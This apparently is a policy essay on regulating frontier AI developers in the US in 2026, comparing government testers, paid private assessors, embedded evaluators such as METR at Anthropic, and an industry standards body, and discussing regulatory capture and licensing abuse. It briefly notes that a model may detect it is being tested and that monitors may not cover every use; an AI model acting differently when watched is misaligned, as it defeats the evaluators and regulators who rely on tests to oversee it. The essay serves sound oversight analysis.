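Amodei's essay is an outline that doesn't yet set a penalty for a breach. It also leaves others to define the thresholds, which is the hardest part. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman gave the government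 no role and named no way to enforce the limits.

### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. Republicans will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz has chaired. In October the committee's senior Democrat published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The senator's framework may now matter more than the draft Cruz was negotiating, because the majority party usually makes its senior member the committee's chair.

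A stronger federal law is therefore more likely than it was in the summer, but President Trump can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He has tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, and the White House Accord leaves companies to police themselves. To reach an agreement with him, Democrats may have to give up some of the states' powers in exchange for federal rules. Amodei now argues against such a broad exchange. In a passage quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

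States may act first. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has split from other technology companies over the proposal. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* lists accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside testing as possible next steps for other states. If a large state went further and required approval before release, developers would probably seek it for every frontier model, because few could do without customers in California or New York.

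## Who would check the companies, and who would write the rules?

A government that licenses frontier developers has to know how their models behave, how the companies train them and whether the safeguards work. The companies have most of that knowledge. A regulator can hire people who have worked for them, though some will hope to go back. It can let a company's own employees do the checking, as the FAA did at Boeing, but the company still pays their wages. It can also use outside experts, but unless a law gives them access, they see only what the company agrees to show them.

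### Four ways to check a developer

One option is a government agency with its own testers. Another is a regulatory market, in which government authorises private bodies to assess companies against public standards. A third is to embed evaluators in the companies, as Anthropic has allowed. The fourth is a standards body that belongs to the companies.

| | Who pays? | Who chooses the assessor? | What can the assessor see? | Who can act on a bad finding? |
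|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory fee | The agency | Whatever the law entitles it to see | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Regulatory market | Usually the developer | The developer, unless the law assigns an assessor | Whatever the contract and the assessor's authorisation provide | The assessor can refuse a certificate, and the government can strike off a lax assessor |
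| Embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | Nearly everything the company's own risk team sees | The company, though the evaluator can publish |
| Industry standards body | Mostly the member companies | The body its members set up | Whatever members agree to share | The body, if its members give it the power |

The agency has the fewest conflicts of interest, because a developer cannot choose the tester or stop paying it. Recruiting staff is harder, because AI companies pay so well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay on Amodei's proposals, writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

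AI companies earn enough to fund such an agency, however. If each tester cost $500,000 a year, 300 of them would cost $150 million. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. American financial regulators can already pay more than the ordinary civil service does, and Congress could let an AI agency do the same. A levy also carries some risk of making the agency dependent on the companies, since drug companies' fees to the FDA came with deadlines for its reviews.

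### When the company pays the assessor

In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI, in which developers would hire private assessors. Like the certifiers in Ball's plan, these assessors would have a reason to please the developers whose business they need.

Esther Duflo and colleagues measured the effect of that incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay a private auditor. Their two-year experiment, published in 2013, covered 473 factories. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

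Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's had given the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's had. When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose, which closed the gap.

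An AI assessor could depend more on each client than Arthur Andersen did on Enron. Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. An assessor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each.

Anthropic recognised this problem in the framework it proposed in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would require a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. This would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator ("evaluator shopping"). By Hashim's account, the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker because it let evaluators certify themselves. The evidence from Gujarat supports combining the June version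 with repeat measurements.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An assessor who sees only a finished model is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo tests AI models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain if companies accepted this argument, but the Hugging Face example is hard to dispute.

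Ordinary outside testing gives an assessor little time or independence. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Its evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

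In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, details of how it builds its models. It encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand that it remove information in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic makes the final decision on what belongs in those categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had.

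Anthropic withholds model designs from evaluators partly because they also work with its rivals and might leak the designs. This worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a digital key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The six evaluators therefore work separately from the rest of METR.

There is no good way yet to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly what Anthropic earns in nine hours. AI companies have also given METR free use of their models. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and each of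 the two expects to invest at least $1 billion in their joint field over five years, according to 春夏冬. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has a valuable partnership to protect.

Anthropic would prefer evaluators to get their money from a fund with many contributors, or from governments. It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

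### What the evaluators have found

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it judged that one section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). In October METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards, and it doubted that the company's method would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not.

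In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings suggest that METR does not simply try to please the company it assesses.

Outsiders can't check all of the reasoning, though. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the one it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, but much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations,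 so readers have to trust METR's choice between them.

Karpf thinks that voluntary evaluators can't work. Bank examiners have power because the law places them in banks and backs them with fines, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He also predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He is right that METR lacks authority. METR's reports are some evidence against the rest of his criticism, but so far METR has agreed with Anthropic on the main question, whether the risk was low. Nobody knows what METR or Anthropic would do if METR concluded, just before a profitable release, that the risk was high.

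A licensing law could give evaluators the authority they lack, including access that a company couldn't withdraw. They would send the regulator a full report, and the public would get an edited version. Anthropic could then protect its secrets without hiding evidence from the regulator.

### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Hassabis for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the work needs highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

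The companies had been discussing a safety standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how the body would enforce its standards.

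Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from them. American law requires brokers that deal with the public to join a body of this kind. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. Under the September plan, the AI body would also be funded by its industry, but the government would not supervise it. A member that disliked a standard could presumably leave and keep selling its models. The nuclear industry's inspectors had a similar weakness at Peach Bottom, until the government regulator closed the plant.

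Smaller companies worry about who will write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Competition law might stop the worst abuses, but it could also stop useful cooperation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) describes a bill with a limited exemption for companies that share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. An agreement on how carefully to test models, or how fast to release them, would need a broader exemption.

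### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want. This is partly because each company has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors costs 100 million customers $5 each a year and brings five companies $100 million each. Each company can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers would spend a day fighting it to save $5.

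The prospect of a job in the industry can also influence regulators. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and to clients of law firms that later hired them, than to others. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues of government lawyers who prosecuted financial fraud found that those who left to defend companies had mostly been tougher in office, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. An AI regulator could reduce the risk by making senior staff wait before joining a developer, but a long wait would deter the experts it most needs.

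Expensive standards can also protect large companies, even when officials show no favouritism. If the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Wheeler's warning that broadcasting licences came to protect their holders applies here too. He still calls for AI standards and a new federal agency to enforce them in the same Brookings essay, but he would apply the standards to everyone, not just a few holders of a "golden ticket".

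David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had acknowledged in September that his support for regulation attracts this accusation.

### Money on both sides

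OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but that covered many subjects besides AI.

Campaign money is larger and more clearly divided. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws and wants light national rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early sums total $190 million to oppose or lighten regulation and $20 million to support it.

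This spending is evidence against the view that AI regulation is simply a plot by big companies. If strict rules reliably enriched established firms, Meta should be campaigning for them. But the spending doesn't rule out regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that might have to comply, and Meta trails the leading developers, so both could oppose rules because they would favour the leaders.

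The companies can also agree on one part of a law while disagreeing about the rest. Kitson reports that OpenAI has backed the House plan by Obernolte and Trahan and the Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, both of which would override state laws, as Brockman's political group also wants. A company can therefore publicly support regulation and still end up with fewer rules than before.

Size thresholds partly address the worry about start-ups. Under California's revenue threshold, a company that earns $100 million is exempt from the law's main duties. Computing thresholds cover more small firms as chips get cheaper, and a revenue threshold avoids that problem. But it also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model. A government could apply the law to such companies and pay for their tests, which would protect competition while ensuring that dangerous models are still examined.

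### Does a company's interest make a rule bad?

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. It backed international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. The protocol was a great success even though DuPont stood to gain from it. Similarly, Sacks's interests as a venture capitalist don't prove him wrong.

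Under a more useful test, a clause fails if the company would benefit from it even when the public gets no protection. A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model for research passes, because it burdens the company with the best model the most and the public gets the delay at the same time. Compulsory embedded evaluators also pass, although Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Anthropic does gain when its rivals have to accept evaluators it has already admitted, but the public also gains because more companies are inspected.

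Clauses that override state law often fail the test. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal described the override in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress passed it in that form, companies would be free of state rules immediately, while the public waited for institutions that might never work. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only with a federal system at least as strict, which would have solved the problem. A law could also delay the override until the federal assessors were at work.

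### When the government is the danger

A licence gives officials power over companies as well as duties towards the public. In September 1972 President Nixon said on tape that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its television station needed a licence renewal. Within months, people with ties to Nixon challenged the licences of the Post's two stations in Florida. The challenges failed, but they cost the company a lot of money and caused it a lot of worry.

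A regulator can influence a company with a threat, without making any formal decision. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the head of the American communications regulator, suggested that broadcasters could face action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's programme off the air for almost a week. Officials can also sell permission. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips in China in return for export licences.

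Anthropic's two disputes with the Trump administration in 2026 show why a government's purpose matters. The directive on Fable 5 concerned a supposed flaw in the model's safeguards, the kind of flaw a licensing authority should examine. The "supply-chain risk" label followed Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of its models. Under a licensing system, an official who wanted Anthropic to allow those uses could have delayed approval of its next model until the company agreed.

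A six-month delay costs North 20, so it would do better to accept any unrelated demand that cost less. The official could delay the application without refusing it, so North would have no refusal to challenge in court.

A licensing law therefore needs to set a deadline for decisions, as well as narrow grounds for refusal, written reasons and a quick appeal. If the agency misses the deadline, the law could let the company ask a judge to order a decision. The model should not be approved automatically, because a dangerous one could then get through when the agency was short of staff. Congress could also bar the agency from considering a company's government contracts or what its models say about politics.

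An independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms, would give some further protection. That protection may not be reliable in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2025 let President Trump remove members of several such commissions while they challenged their removal in court.

Officials could favour a friendly company by approving its model on weak evidence. This is hard to prove when only the agency has seen the test results. If independent evaluators gave every developer the same tests and published what they could, a company refused a licence could show a judge that a rival with worse results had received one.
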